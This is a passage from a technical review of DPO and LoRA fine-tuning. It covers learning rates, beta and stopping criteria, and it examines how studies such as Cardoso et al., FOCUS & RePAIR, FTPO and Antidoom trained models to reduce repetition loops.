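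A low learning rate does not by itself prevent DPO from making a model worse. Pipano and colleagues used a rate typical of full-parameter training, which is very low for an adapter, and DPO still reduced their model's win rate to 34.7% after four epochs. Their very small beta probably contributed, since the loss would have flattened very late.

### The best learning rate for each method

Schulman and colleagues compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full-parameter training, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and many learning rates. They measured loss for SFT on two public datasets and reward for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

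In both settings, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training. A formula fitted to SFT runs on 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8. The best LoRA rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of about 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, which would make sense if an adapter learns slowly at first.

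They have no good explanation for the ratio of ten. Their calculation suggests that the ratio should be the model's width divided by twice alpha, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and an alpha of 32. The calculated ratio also varies with the width, but the measured ratio did not. Ten is therefore a rule of thumb for the usual adapter settings, and a developer who changes alpha or the starting values of $A$ should expect a different ratio.

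None of these experiments used DPO, but *BA-DPO* provides a small check because it calibrated its LoRA learning rate against full-parameter training. At ten times the full-parameter rate, LoRA amplified the bias under study about as much as full-parameter training did, and the correction removed it about as well, with differences within the variation between random seeds. At a higher rate, the model changed too quickly for the correction to compensate.

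### Comparing the methods fairly

According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide for users of its training service, people often keep their full-parameter learning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. If the LoRA model then loops less, the most likely explanation is that training barely changed it. The opposite mistake is to run full-parameter DPO at $10^{-4}$, a normal rate for an adapter. This is at least a hundred times the usual rate for full-parameter DPO and could make its output degenerate. In both comparisons, LoRA would appear to protect against looping, even if it had no such effect when training changed both models equally.

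Setting the LoRA learning rate to ten times the full-parameter rate isn't always enough. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) did this when training a small model to classify unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds for each method. Full-parameter training scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. But both methods did best on validation data at a quarter of the chosen rates, so the ratio of ten was right but both rates were too high. Moving to the better rate gained LoRA 3.4 percentage points and full-parameter training only 0.2.

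Numerical precision can also distort the comparison. Many developers store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding $5\times10^{-7}$ to a weight of that size has no effect after rounding. *BA-DPO* kept 32-bit copies of the weights for this reason. In a full-parameter run without such copies, many weights would never change, and the model might loop less only because training had barely affected it.

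A fair test would start both methods from the same SFT model and use the same preference pairs, beta, batch size and precision. It would try several learning rates for each method, with the LoRA range about ten times higher, and repeat the runs with different seeds. At regular checkpoints, the researchers would generate responses to held-out prompts with identical decoding settings and record the loop rate, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the preference accuracy (the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin).

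They could then plot loop rate against KL for each method. If the two curves match, LoRA reduces repetition only by moving the model less, and a lower learning rate would do the same for full-parameter DPO. If the LoRA curve is lower at the same KL, the adapter itself helps. Plotting every checkpoint also avoids the problem that Liu and colleagues found in SFT, where several learning rates reach the same fit with different amounts of forgetting.

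Loops can themselves raise KL, so comparing a full-parameter model that loops a lot with a LoRA model of equal KL may hide part of the difference between them. Comparing the models at equal preference accuracy avoids this, since accuracy is measured only on the fixed pairs. But accuracy stops being informative once both models get nearly every pair right, so it is better to make both comparisons.

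### High learning rates and repetitive text

Meng, Xia and Chen give the most explicit warning about learning rates and repetition in the code repository for *SimPO* (2024), their variant of DPO that uses no reference model. They call the learning rate the most critical setting in preference optimisation, and say that a large one, such as $10^{-5}$, can make a model write incoherent sentences or "completely repetitive responses". They recommend trying $3\times10^{-7}$, $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and used rates in that range for their released models.

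The warning is based on experience with many training runs, but it comes without loop rates or example outputs, and it concerns SimPO rather than DPO. The threshold also shouldn't be applied to LoRA. *Diverse Preference Learning* used exactly $10^{-5}$ with an adapter, which by the rule of ten corresponds to a full-parameter rate of about $10^{-6}$, inside the recommended range.

By the same rule, the $10^{-4}$ in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* corresponds to the rate in the warning. The study's smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) was prone to degenerate outputs after preference training, but the study reports no such general problem for its larger models. The paper attributes this mainly to the model's size, which probably made it more sensitive to noisy labels. The paper doesn't count loops or test whether a lower rate would have helped.

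Other reports are anecdotal. In a post on Hugging Face, BramVanroy (2024) described a Mistral-based model that often wrote one or two sensible tokens and then repeated a string of slashes and asterisks. The chosen responses came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from a weaker model. The settings were ordinary for full-parameter DPO, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a beta of 0.01 and one epoch. BramVanroy then cut the learning rate to $10^{-7}$, dropped one of the two datasets and shortened the maximum length. The problem seemed to go away at first but came back on some prompts.

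This case suggests that a low learning rate doesn't guarantee clean output. Commenters offered several explanations, including pairs that were too easy to tell apart and stray formatting characters in the chosen responses. If the formatting explanation is right, DPO was teaching the model to write those characters. One commenter had seen similar behaviour in Mistral 7B with a beta above 0.5, and also after too many epochs. The observation about epochs fits over-optimisation, but the one about beta is harder to explain because a larger beta should make the loss flatten sooner. The commenter gave no measurements for either.

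### Measured effects of beta

Oi and colleagues trained four models on the GSM8K mathematics problems with three values of beta. These are the accuracies for ordinary DPO:

| Model | Beta 0.5 | Beta 1.0 | Beta 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.47% | 64.37% | 63.91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.71% | 77.03% | 75.82% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.87% | 86.96% | 86.73% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 66.94% | 67.78% | 67.63% |

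Tripling beta changed accuracy by less than two points on every model. Two models did best at 0.5 and two at 1.0. Repeated runs at a beta of 1.0 varied by only about 0.2 points, so some of these differences are probably real, but no single value was best for every model. All three betas are high compared with the usual 0.1, so the experiment provides little evidence about the lower range, where the loss flattens late.

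Their own variant, ADPO, was more sensitive to beta on one model, Llama-3-8B, where its accuracy fell from 68.61% at a beta of 0.5 to 64.90% at 1.5. ADPO splits each response into short pieces and applies the log-sigmoid to each one separately, so the loss can flatten for one piece while still training the model on another.

Oi and colleagues did not measure repetition but reported average response lengths for their main runs. Gemma's responses to the harder MATH problems averaged 895.2 with DPO and 2,192.3 with ADPO. Oi and colleagues suggest that ADPO encourages more explicit reasoning, but a minority of responses that looped until the length limit could also raise the average this much. Distinguishing these explanations would require a count of the responses that reached the limit.

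Plaut compared betas of 0.05 and 0.1 on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools and gets separate scores for safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, using three random splits. Some runs trained for safety first and then for helpfulness, to see how much of the safety gain remained.

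The lower beta moved the scores slightly further, as theory predicts. On average, the models kept 84% of the safety gain after the second round at both values. Individual models varied more, with Mistral NeMo keeping 79% at a beta of 0.05 and 64% at 0.1, but the confidence intervals overlap. Plaut did not report repetition either. Some could have shown up, because the models ran at temperature 0 and the software cut off any attempt that reached 8,000 tokens. However, the paper gives no count of those cut-offs.

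Chai's controller changes beta during training in two ways. A fast loop raises beta on batches where the model is uncertain, multiplying it by $1 + 4H$, where $H$ is a measure of the batch's entropy. An $H$ of 0.5 triples beta for that batch. Adam doesn't cancel this, because it makes some batches count more than others within the same run. A slow loop tracks a running average of the KL divergence and adjusts the base value of beta towards a KL target of 0.04:

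$$\beta \leftarrow \beta \exp\left(0.01 \cdot \frac{\text{KL} - 0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

If the KL stays at twice its target, beta grows by 1% per step, so doubling takes about 70 steps, more than half of Chai's 120-step run.

Chai's explanation seems to conflict with this rule, because the paper attributes drift from the reference model to high beta, while the controller raises beta when the drift is too large. Both can be right at different margins, since doubling beta from 0.1 to 0.2 increases a pair's gradient when its margin is below about 9 and reduces it above that.

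In a preliminary comparison of fixed betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on 50 prompts, 0.2 did best, beating the untrained model 92% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 200 other prompts, the controller beat the untrained model 87.0% of the time and beat the fixed-beta model 86.3% of the time. The second figure is odd, because the controller and the fixed-beta model had similar win rates against the untrained model. Chai did not measure repetition, and the result needs replication because the whole study used about 300 preference pairs and a single random seed, and the judges often disagreed.

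### When to stop training

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Barla and colleagues call this unreliable for DPO, because that loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of a model's responses.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen responses become less likely. It is also computed on text the model didn't generate, so loops that the model would fall into during generation don't affect it. Holding out some pairs detects memorisation of the training pairs but doesn't address either problem.

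BramVanroy's model had a held-out loss of 0.013 and ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly, but its output was unusable. With a beta of 0.01, a loss that low requires an average margin of at least 430. On a typical pair, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's was therefore more than $e^{400}$ times what it was under the reference model. The low loss was a sign that the model had moved extremely far from the reference model.

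A better check is to generate text from each checkpoint with the decoding settings users will get, and compare it with text from the model before DPO. The most direct measurements are the share of responses that contain loops and the share that reach the length limit. Some prompts should differ from those in the preference data, since the damage may appear on such prompts first. A judge's win rate helps detect other kinds of decline, provided the judge doesn't favour long or repetitive answers.

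The training log can give an earlier warning if it reports the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately. Hugging Face's trainer does this, though it multiplies both log-ratios and the margin by beta. A steady fall in the chosen log-ratio indicates likelihood displacement. It doesn't show which outputs became more likely, so it is a reason to inspect generated text, not proof of repetition.

Detecting rare loops requires a fairly large sample. If 1% of responses loop, a check of 50 prompts will miss the problem about 60% of the time, while a check of 300 will miss it about 5% of the time.

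## Training against repetition with repetitive outputs as rejected examples

Developers can use DPO to reduce repetition loops by making looping outputs the rejected examples in preference pairs. In the studies that have tried this, repetition fell in almost every run, though some models lost other abilities. None of the studies compared LoRA with full-parameter DPO, so they are not evidence that LoRA itself limits repetition.

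### Building pairs from a model's own loops

The developer runs the model on many prompts and uses the responses that loop as rejected examples. The developer then pairs each one with a chosen response to the same prompt that doesn't loop. The chosen response can be another attempt by the same model, a different model's response or a reference answer.

SFT examples almost never contain the same sentence ten times in a row, so SFT gives the model no training on what to write after ten copies of a sentence. DPO also trains on the rejected response, and its push on that response is a sum over all the tokens:

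$$\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

If the rejected response $y_l$ is a loop, most of the contexts $y_{l,<t}$ already contain several copies of the repeated text. DPO makes another copy less likely after each of these contexts.

The softmax gradient scales the push on a token of probability $p$ by $1-p$. A token that starts a loop with a probability of 0.4 gets a push of 0.6, while a token in a late copy with a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.01. If the two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. DPO therefore tends to act most strongly per token just after the responses diverge, before the loop is nearly certain.

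Long loops also make the DPO loss flatten early, because the margin adds up log-ratios over the whole response. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token in a 4,000-token loop by 0.01 and leaves the chosen response unchanged. The margin is then 40, and with a beta of 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.018. But the probability of a looping token that started at 0.99 has only fallen to 0.98, and the chance of another full copy of a 20-token sentence has only fallen from 82% to 67%. A developer can avoid this by dividing each log-ratio by the length of the response, or by training only on the place where the loop starts.

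### Fewer loops in document transcription

Cardoso and colleagues built their preference pairs from 23,726 scanned pages. Four models trained with supervised fine-tuning transcribed every page, and the reference transcription served as a fifth candidate. This gave ten possible pairs per page, or 237,260 in total. A large vision-language model scored the candidates for completeness, accuracy, formatting and adherence to the required structure. After filtering, 49,170 pairs remained. Wherever possible, the team retained looping outputs as rejected responses.

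They then ran DPO on five models and tested them on 496 other pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. An output counted as a loop if it reached the token limit and also contained repeated n-grams. All five DPO models were full-parameter; the team used LoRA only in separate SFT runs. Converted from percentages to pages, the results are:

| Model | Loops after SFT | Loops after SFT and DPO | Reported relative fall |
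|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 3 (or 2) | 40.6% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 56.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 75.0% |

The average relative fall in loop rate is 59.4%. The paper gives two rates for olmOCR after DPO, 0.60% in the comparison of loop rates and 0.40% in the main results. The average is based on the higher rate and would be 63.3% with the lower one.

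The headline reduction of 87.6% represents a fall from eight pages to one. If DPO had made no difference, a split at least that favourable to DPO would occur about 2% of the time. For the fall from eight pages to five, that probability is about 29%. The strongest evidence is the result for Gemma, which had by far the most loops before DPO, and the fall in the count across all five models.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B were more mixed. Before any fine-tuning, it looped on only three pages, though it also transcribed badly. SFT raised the count to 16, and DPO reduced it to seven. DPO lowered this model's transcription score from 0.819 to 0.793, while the other four scores rose slightly or stayed almost the same.

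It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the loops in the dataset. If the four models looped on 1% to 3% of pages, as most of the models did on the test pages after SFT, their roughly 95,000 outputs included 950 to 2,850 loops. Each could appear in at most four pairs, so most of the 49,170 pairs probably contrasted a better transcription with a worse one, with no loop in either. A control run without the looping examples would have shown whether they mattered, but the team doesn't report one.

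Cardoso and colleagues write that they did not use their benchmark for model selection, but also that they chose the DPO settings partly by benchmark performance. If they did use the test pages to choose settings, the rates after DPO are probably a little too favourable.

Even a low loop rate can add a lot of processing time, because a looping request occupies the hardware until it reaches the token limit. The team estimates that replacing loops with requests of average length could cut total processing time by more than 42% in some cases. After DPO, the models still tended to repeat text from a page's header, footer or margin in the main text field. A simple matching program removed over 80% of these copies.

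### Chat models and a production system

Before DharmaOCR, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) applied the method to two of their company's chat models, with 7 and 29 billion parameters, in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. They credit the idea to the developers of DeepSeek LLM. They searched an archive of their models' responses for repetition and generated clean responses to the same requests, which gave about 40,000 pairs.

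They kept only the pairs in which both responses looked like something the model could have written, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so predictable text scores low. Both responses had to score below the 95th percentile of the model's own outputs. Loops are highly predictable and should pass easily, so the filter probably removed mostly pairs whose clean response was unusual for the model. About 7,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger one.

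They tested both models on requests that tend to provoke repetition. A "cycle" is output that repeats until the context is full. A "repetition" is a passage of more than 20 characters that occurs at least seven times, or one of more than 100 characters that occurs at least twice in a row.

| Model | Cycles before DPO | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
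| 29B | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

Both kinds of repetition fell by more than half in both models. The paper doesn't give the number of test requests, so the precision of these rates is unknown. It also doesn't state whether DPO used LoRA. Kutalev and Markoff used adapters for their preference model and for reinforcement learning, but the learning rates in their other DPO runs were $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$, which would be extremely low for an adapter. This suggests but doesn't prove that they trained all the parameters.

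In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) describe their system, which used a language model to explain the code of banking software. A job that normally took 28 minutes could take up to 160 because the model kept looping. The loops took three forms: near-identical business rules, the same method name repeated in a list of calls, and endless closing statements in code for diagrams.

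For each fault, they wrote variants of the failing prompts, checked that the variants also caused loops, and paired a correct output with rejected outputs containing 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats. They then ran DPO for three epochs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$.

| Fault | Test cases | Loop rate before DPO | Loop rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Method calls | 25 | 60% | 2% |
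| Diagram code | 28 | 45% | 0% |

The 2% rate can't come from a single run on 25 cases, since one loop would be 4%. One loop in two runs would give 2%, but the paper doesn't describe such a calculation. The 45% rate can't come from a single run on 28 cases either, since 12 loops would be 43% and 13 would be 46%. These rates may be averages over several runs or rough estimates.

The effect on method calls is still large, with loops falling from about 15 in 25 cases to at most one. The result for business rules is weaker. Two runs before DPO produced 4 and 9 loops in 30 cases, so the rate varied between runs. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all three faults, but a fall from 4 in 30 to 0 in 30 gives a p-value of about 0.11. Zero loops in 30 cases is also compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

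They also trained separate models on each number of repeats. With only two repeats in the rejected examples, 5% to 8% of outputs still looped. With 8 or 16 repeats, the rates were the same as in the table. This would make sense if DPO has to train on contexts that already contain several copies, but with so few test cases, the difference is one or two outputs per fault.

The paper also doesn't state whether DPO used LoRA. The original model apparently had a LoRA adapter, because the team served it both with a separate adapter and with the adapter merged into the weights. It looped in most runs with both setups. Beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs at once, was another remedy. It eliminated the loops in 20 runs without any training, provided it stopped as soon as it had enough finished candidates.

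### When the pairs teach the wrong lesson

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failures in *One Byte, One Token*. They converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads and writes single bytes instead of tokens. By their measure, 46% of the converted model's answers contained repeated sequences of eight bytes or more, so they tried to remove the repetition through further training. All of their training was full-parameter.

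They sampled 61,600 responses with the software that normally interrupts loops switched off. A response counted as bad if it reached the length limit, if its repetition rate was at least 10%, or if it repeated whole sentences at least twice. By this definition, 11.9% were bad. The rejected responses were much longer than the chosen ones, with a median of 4,918 bytes against 634, so the team divided each log-ratio by the length of its response:

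$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{|y_l|} - \gamma\right) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $t$ is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $|y|$ is its length. The constant $\gamma = 0.5$ sets a target for the gap between the two rewards, and the last term, with $\alpha = 0.2$, is an SFT term for the chosen response. Beta was 2.0, which isn't comparable with the usual 0.1 because the log-ratios are now averages.

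DPO on 4,460 pairs reduced the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%. But on 300 school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.7% and its average output length tripled. The mathematics test used greedy decoding, whereas the team had collected its samples at temperature 1.0. Some of the longer outputs may therefore have been loops that sampling would have avoided, though the paper doesn't include a count of them.

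In another run, Zhang and colleagues first used SFT on the model's own shortest correct answers and then ran DPO on 7,004 pairs, which brought accuracy back up to 92.7%. A further round reduced bad samples to 0.2%, but 211 of 252 answers now contained fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The team had used the shortest clean response as the preferred example in each pair, and those responses often contained no reasoning. DPO had taught the model to skip its reasoning, which left little text in which it could loop.

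The team then changed its pairing rule. The chosen response must now contain at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, in the same language, and their total lengths should be as close as possible. With DPO, the model learns from any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, so if the looping responses are always longer than the clean ones, it also learns to be brief.

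Repetition increased in one small run of 28 steps on 218 pairs. Preference accuracy was 0.375, worse than guessing, so the model had not learned to prefer the clean responses. A run that short barely changes the weights unless the learning rate is high, and the increase may have been noise. Another run on 169 pairs also failed to reduce repetition. However, SFT on 200 clean continuations of long prompts reduced repetition on one long Chinese task from 20% to 0%. The counts appear to be very small, but the result suggests that rejected loops are not always necessary.

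### Training from the start of the loop

If a loop depends mainly on how it starts, training on thousands of later tokens may be wasteful. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much the start matters. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where the repetition began in each looping text. They then replaced two tokens there with other highly ranked candidates and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

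They separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it:

$$P(\text{long loop}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\,\ell}$$

$R$ is the probability of entering a loop, $\rho$ is the highest probability of staying in it at any step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps that make the text count as repetitive. Halving $R$ halves the bound. Changes in $\rho$ matter far more because they compound over the steps. Over 100 steps, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces its factor in the bound from 0.37 to 0.006.

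RePAIR, their training method, is meant for models that have lost some of their weights to pruning, which makes loops more common. The pruned model supplies a looping text. The original model then writes a new continuation from just before the first repetition. RePAIR compares the two continuations with a margin loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePAIR}} = \max\big(0,\; m + \ell^{+} - \ell^{-}\big)$$

Here $\ell^{+}$ and $\ell^{-}$ are the average per-token negative log-probabilities of the clean and looping continuations, and $m$ is the required gap. Although the paper calls the method token-level, the loss covers every token after the loop starts.

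This loss is much stricter than DPO's. Suppose the clean continuation has an average negative log-probability of 2, so its typical token has a probability of about 14%. RePAIR keeps training until the typical token in the loop is less likely than that by a factor of $e^m$. DPO's loss measures change from the reference model instead, so on a long loop it can flatten while each looping token is still very likely.

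Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on a pruned Llama-3.1-8B that continued Wikipedia passages. The baseline used ordinary SFT. They measured repetition as the average seq-rep-$n$.

| Training | Repeated 3-grams | Repeated 6-grams | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.88% | 6.56% | 23.05 |
| DPO | 9.76% | 3.45% | 23.29 |
| RePAIR | 8.28% | 3.01% | 23.72 |

DPO achieved 88% of RePAIR's reduction in repeated 6-grams and 68% of its reduction in repeated 3-grams, with a smaller increase in perplexity. Both methods left repetition well above the rates in the Wikipedia text itself, which were 2.62% for 3-grams and 0.24% for 6-grams. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of starting at the loop, because the two losses also differ in how they treat length and the reference model. The team fine-tuned its pruned models with LoRA, so the DPO run probably used an adapter as well.

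RePAIR needed only about 4,000 pairs to get close to its result with the full 12,000.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

Paech and colleagues developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains on preferences between single tokens. Each prompt is an unfinished text that stops just before an unwanted word or phrase. The rejected response is the token that would begin it, and the chosen responses are several other tokens that would also fit. For a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

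The training examples come from a sampler written to detect phrases on a banned list. When one appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Each correction provides a rejected token and a list of plausible replacements.

The FTPO loss has three parts. Let $u_j$ be the logit of token $j$, $r$ the rejected token, $C$ the set of chosen tokens, and $\Delta_c = u_c - u_r$ the lead of a chosen token over the rejected one. The preference part is

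$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

With the default $m$ of 2, a chosen token that is as likely as the rejected one has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.5 at a lead of 1 and to zero at a lead of 2, where the chosen token is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. Training therefore concentrates on the chosen tokens that are furthest behind. The preference part of the loss stops affecting training once every chosen token has a lead of at least 2, whereas the DPO loss never stops.

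The other two parts keep the logits near those of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|u_j - u_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(u_j - u_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

$T$ contains the chosen and rejected tokens, which can move freely by up to $\tau$ before any penalty applies. $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary, which has no such allowance. The total loss is

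$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_T\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_N\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

In the published configuration, $\tau$ is 0.5, $\lambda_T$ is 0.05 and $\lambda_N$ is 0.4, so the penalty on unrelated tokens is eight times as strong.

The penalties use logits because probabilities must add up to one. If training makes a very likely token unlikely, the probabilities of other tokens must rise, even if their logits stay the same. A KL penalty would respond to that rise by changing the logits of tokens unrelated to the banned phrase, while a penalty on logits would not.

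### DPO and FTPO against overused phrases

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused words and phrases. They trained the model with both methods on single-token pairs, using rank-256 LoRA adapters in the last five layers and the output layer, and set DPO's beta to 0.1. They scaled the diversity score so that the original model scored 100. One language model scored short pieces of writing, and another scored long stories.

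| Model | Reduction in banned phrases | Diversity | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100 | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 91.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 81.9 | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 73.9 | 54.6 | 26.9 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 101.1 | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 97.7 | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 95.1 | 67.5 | 52.3 |

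DPO removed most of the banned phrases but made word choice more repetitive, reducing lexical diversity to between 74% and 91% of the original. FTPO removed more of the phrases and left diversity and writing quality nearly unchanged.

Paech and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to the lack of a stopping point. In their measurements, the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens kept moving apart throughout DPO training. Writing quality began to drop sharply once the model ranked about 40% of pairs correctly, whereas FTPO could reach nearly 100% with little loss. The squeezing effect is not an obvious explanation, because raising the chosen token and lowering the rejected one cancels it when both follow the same context, but the update can still affect other contexts through the shared weights.

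Raising beta to 1.0 almost eliminated DPO's loss of quality, but it also lowered the reduction in banned phrases to 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same list of 1,000 phrases. This is consistent with beta limiting how far the model moves from the reference model.

Raising FTPO's margin from 2 to 16, which effectively disabled its cut-off, lowered the writing score from 67.8 to 19.6 and made the output degenerate into single repeated words. Preference training through a LoRA adapter can therefore cause severe repetition. This run used FTPO rather than DPO, but DPO has no such cut-off. The adapter had a high rank and covered only a few layers, so a smaller adapter might have prevented the collapse.

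### FTPO against repetition loops

The same approach works on verbatim loops. Liquid AI's version, Antidoom, starts by running a model at low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. When a passage repeats, the first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token, and up to 20 of the model's other likely tokens at that position become the chosen ones.

Loops often start with ordinary tokens. In an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B, " the" began 11.4% of loops, " So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. Suppressing such useful words too strongly would harm the model's reasoning, so the developers used fewer training examples for the most common ones.

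After training, the loop rate on difficult reasoning prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for the LFM model. For Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Test scores also rose, which Liquid AI attributes to the model reaching answers that loops had previously cut off. Before training, the LFM model scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. After training, it scored best at low temperatures, so part of the apparent benefit of higher temperatures had come from avoiding loops.

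Antidoom trains LoRA adapters on the attention, MLP and output matrices. Its developers got the best results with ranks of 128 to 256, at which the adapters learned more and did less damage than at lower ranks. Paech and colleagues also found that a high rank let them train further with less degradation. Paech also wrote the Antidoom post, so the two reports are not independent, and neither gives results for each rank. Still, they count against the idea that a low rank protects a model from repetition.

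Stopping training early, when the chosen tokens were ahead of the rejected ones in only 35% of examples, typically reduced loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Training for longer tended to make the model worse and often created new loops, even though every rejected token in the data was the start of a loop. Because loops can also reappear at other tokens after a successful round, Liquid AI recommends collecting the new loops and training again, which reduced the rate further.

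## Comparisons of LoRA with full-parameter training

No published study appears to have compared repetition after LoRA and full-parameter DPO on the same data. One reason is that full-parameter DPO needs far more memory. Plaut wanted to add a few full-parameter runs to the LoRA experiments, but didn't have enough memory.

No existing comparison measures repetition after DPO with both LoRA and full-parameter training. One team counted loops after SFT with each method. Other teams compared the two methods for DPO, but they measured accuracy, bias or the quality of generated videos.

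### Loop rates after SFT

Before running DPO, Cardoso and colleagues used SFT to train two versions of each of their five document models, one using LoRA and one by updating all the parameters. The table shows how often each version looped on the 496 test pages. It also gives a transcription score, which measures overlap with the correct text and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Loops before SFT | Loops, full-parameter | Loops, LoRA | Score, full-parameter | Score, LoRA |
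|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.60% | 0.928 | 0.926 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 1.01% | 0.917 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.904 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 4.03% | 0.819 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 52.02% | 0.640 | 0.354 |

olmOCR and Nanonets, which other developers had already specialised for reading documents, looped less with LoRA than with full-parameter training, while the three general-purpose models looped more. But Nanonets' score rose by only 0.019 with LoRA, compared with 0.126 with full-parameter training, so a small adapter clearly wasn't enough for that model, even though it was already specialised.

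Four of the five differences are also very small. The full-parameter models looped on 5, 8, 8 and 16 pages, for a total of 37, and the corresponding LoRA models looped on 3, 5, 10 and 20, for a total of 38. If the two methods were equally prone to looping, a gap at least as large in the same direction would occur by chance between 29% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

Only the Gemma result is too large to be due to chance. The full-parameter version looped on 80 pages. The LoRA version looped on 258, more than half the test set and well above the rate before training, and was also much worse at transcription. Perhaps training with the adapter led the model to attempt full transcriptions that it could not yet complete, though the paper doesn't examine this.

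The full-parameter runs used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for three epochs, and the LoRA runs used $10^{-4}$ for four, which matches the rule of ten for LoRA learning rates. However, $10^{-4}$ was also the highest rate the team tried, and LoRA scored lower than full-parameter training on every model, so the best rate for LoRA may have been higher. The paper doesn't give the LoRA rank.

Smaller movement from the starting model doesn't obviously explain these results. If LoRA had stopped partway along the same path as full-parameter training, its loop rate would probably lie between the rate before SFT and the full-parameter rate. That happened only with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, loop rates needn't change steadily during training, and the team didn't measure how far each model moved.

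The Gemma result shows that LoRA doesn't prevent loops in general. It can't show how an adapter affects loops that DPO causes, because the model was trained with SFT, which doesn't train a model to make rejected responses less likely.

### DPO comparisons that measured accuracy

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compares DPO using LoRA with full-parameter DPO on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model had to decide whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. In each of the 283,011 training examples, the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response was the wrong one. DPO's beta was 0.2, and the LoRA adapter had rank 8.

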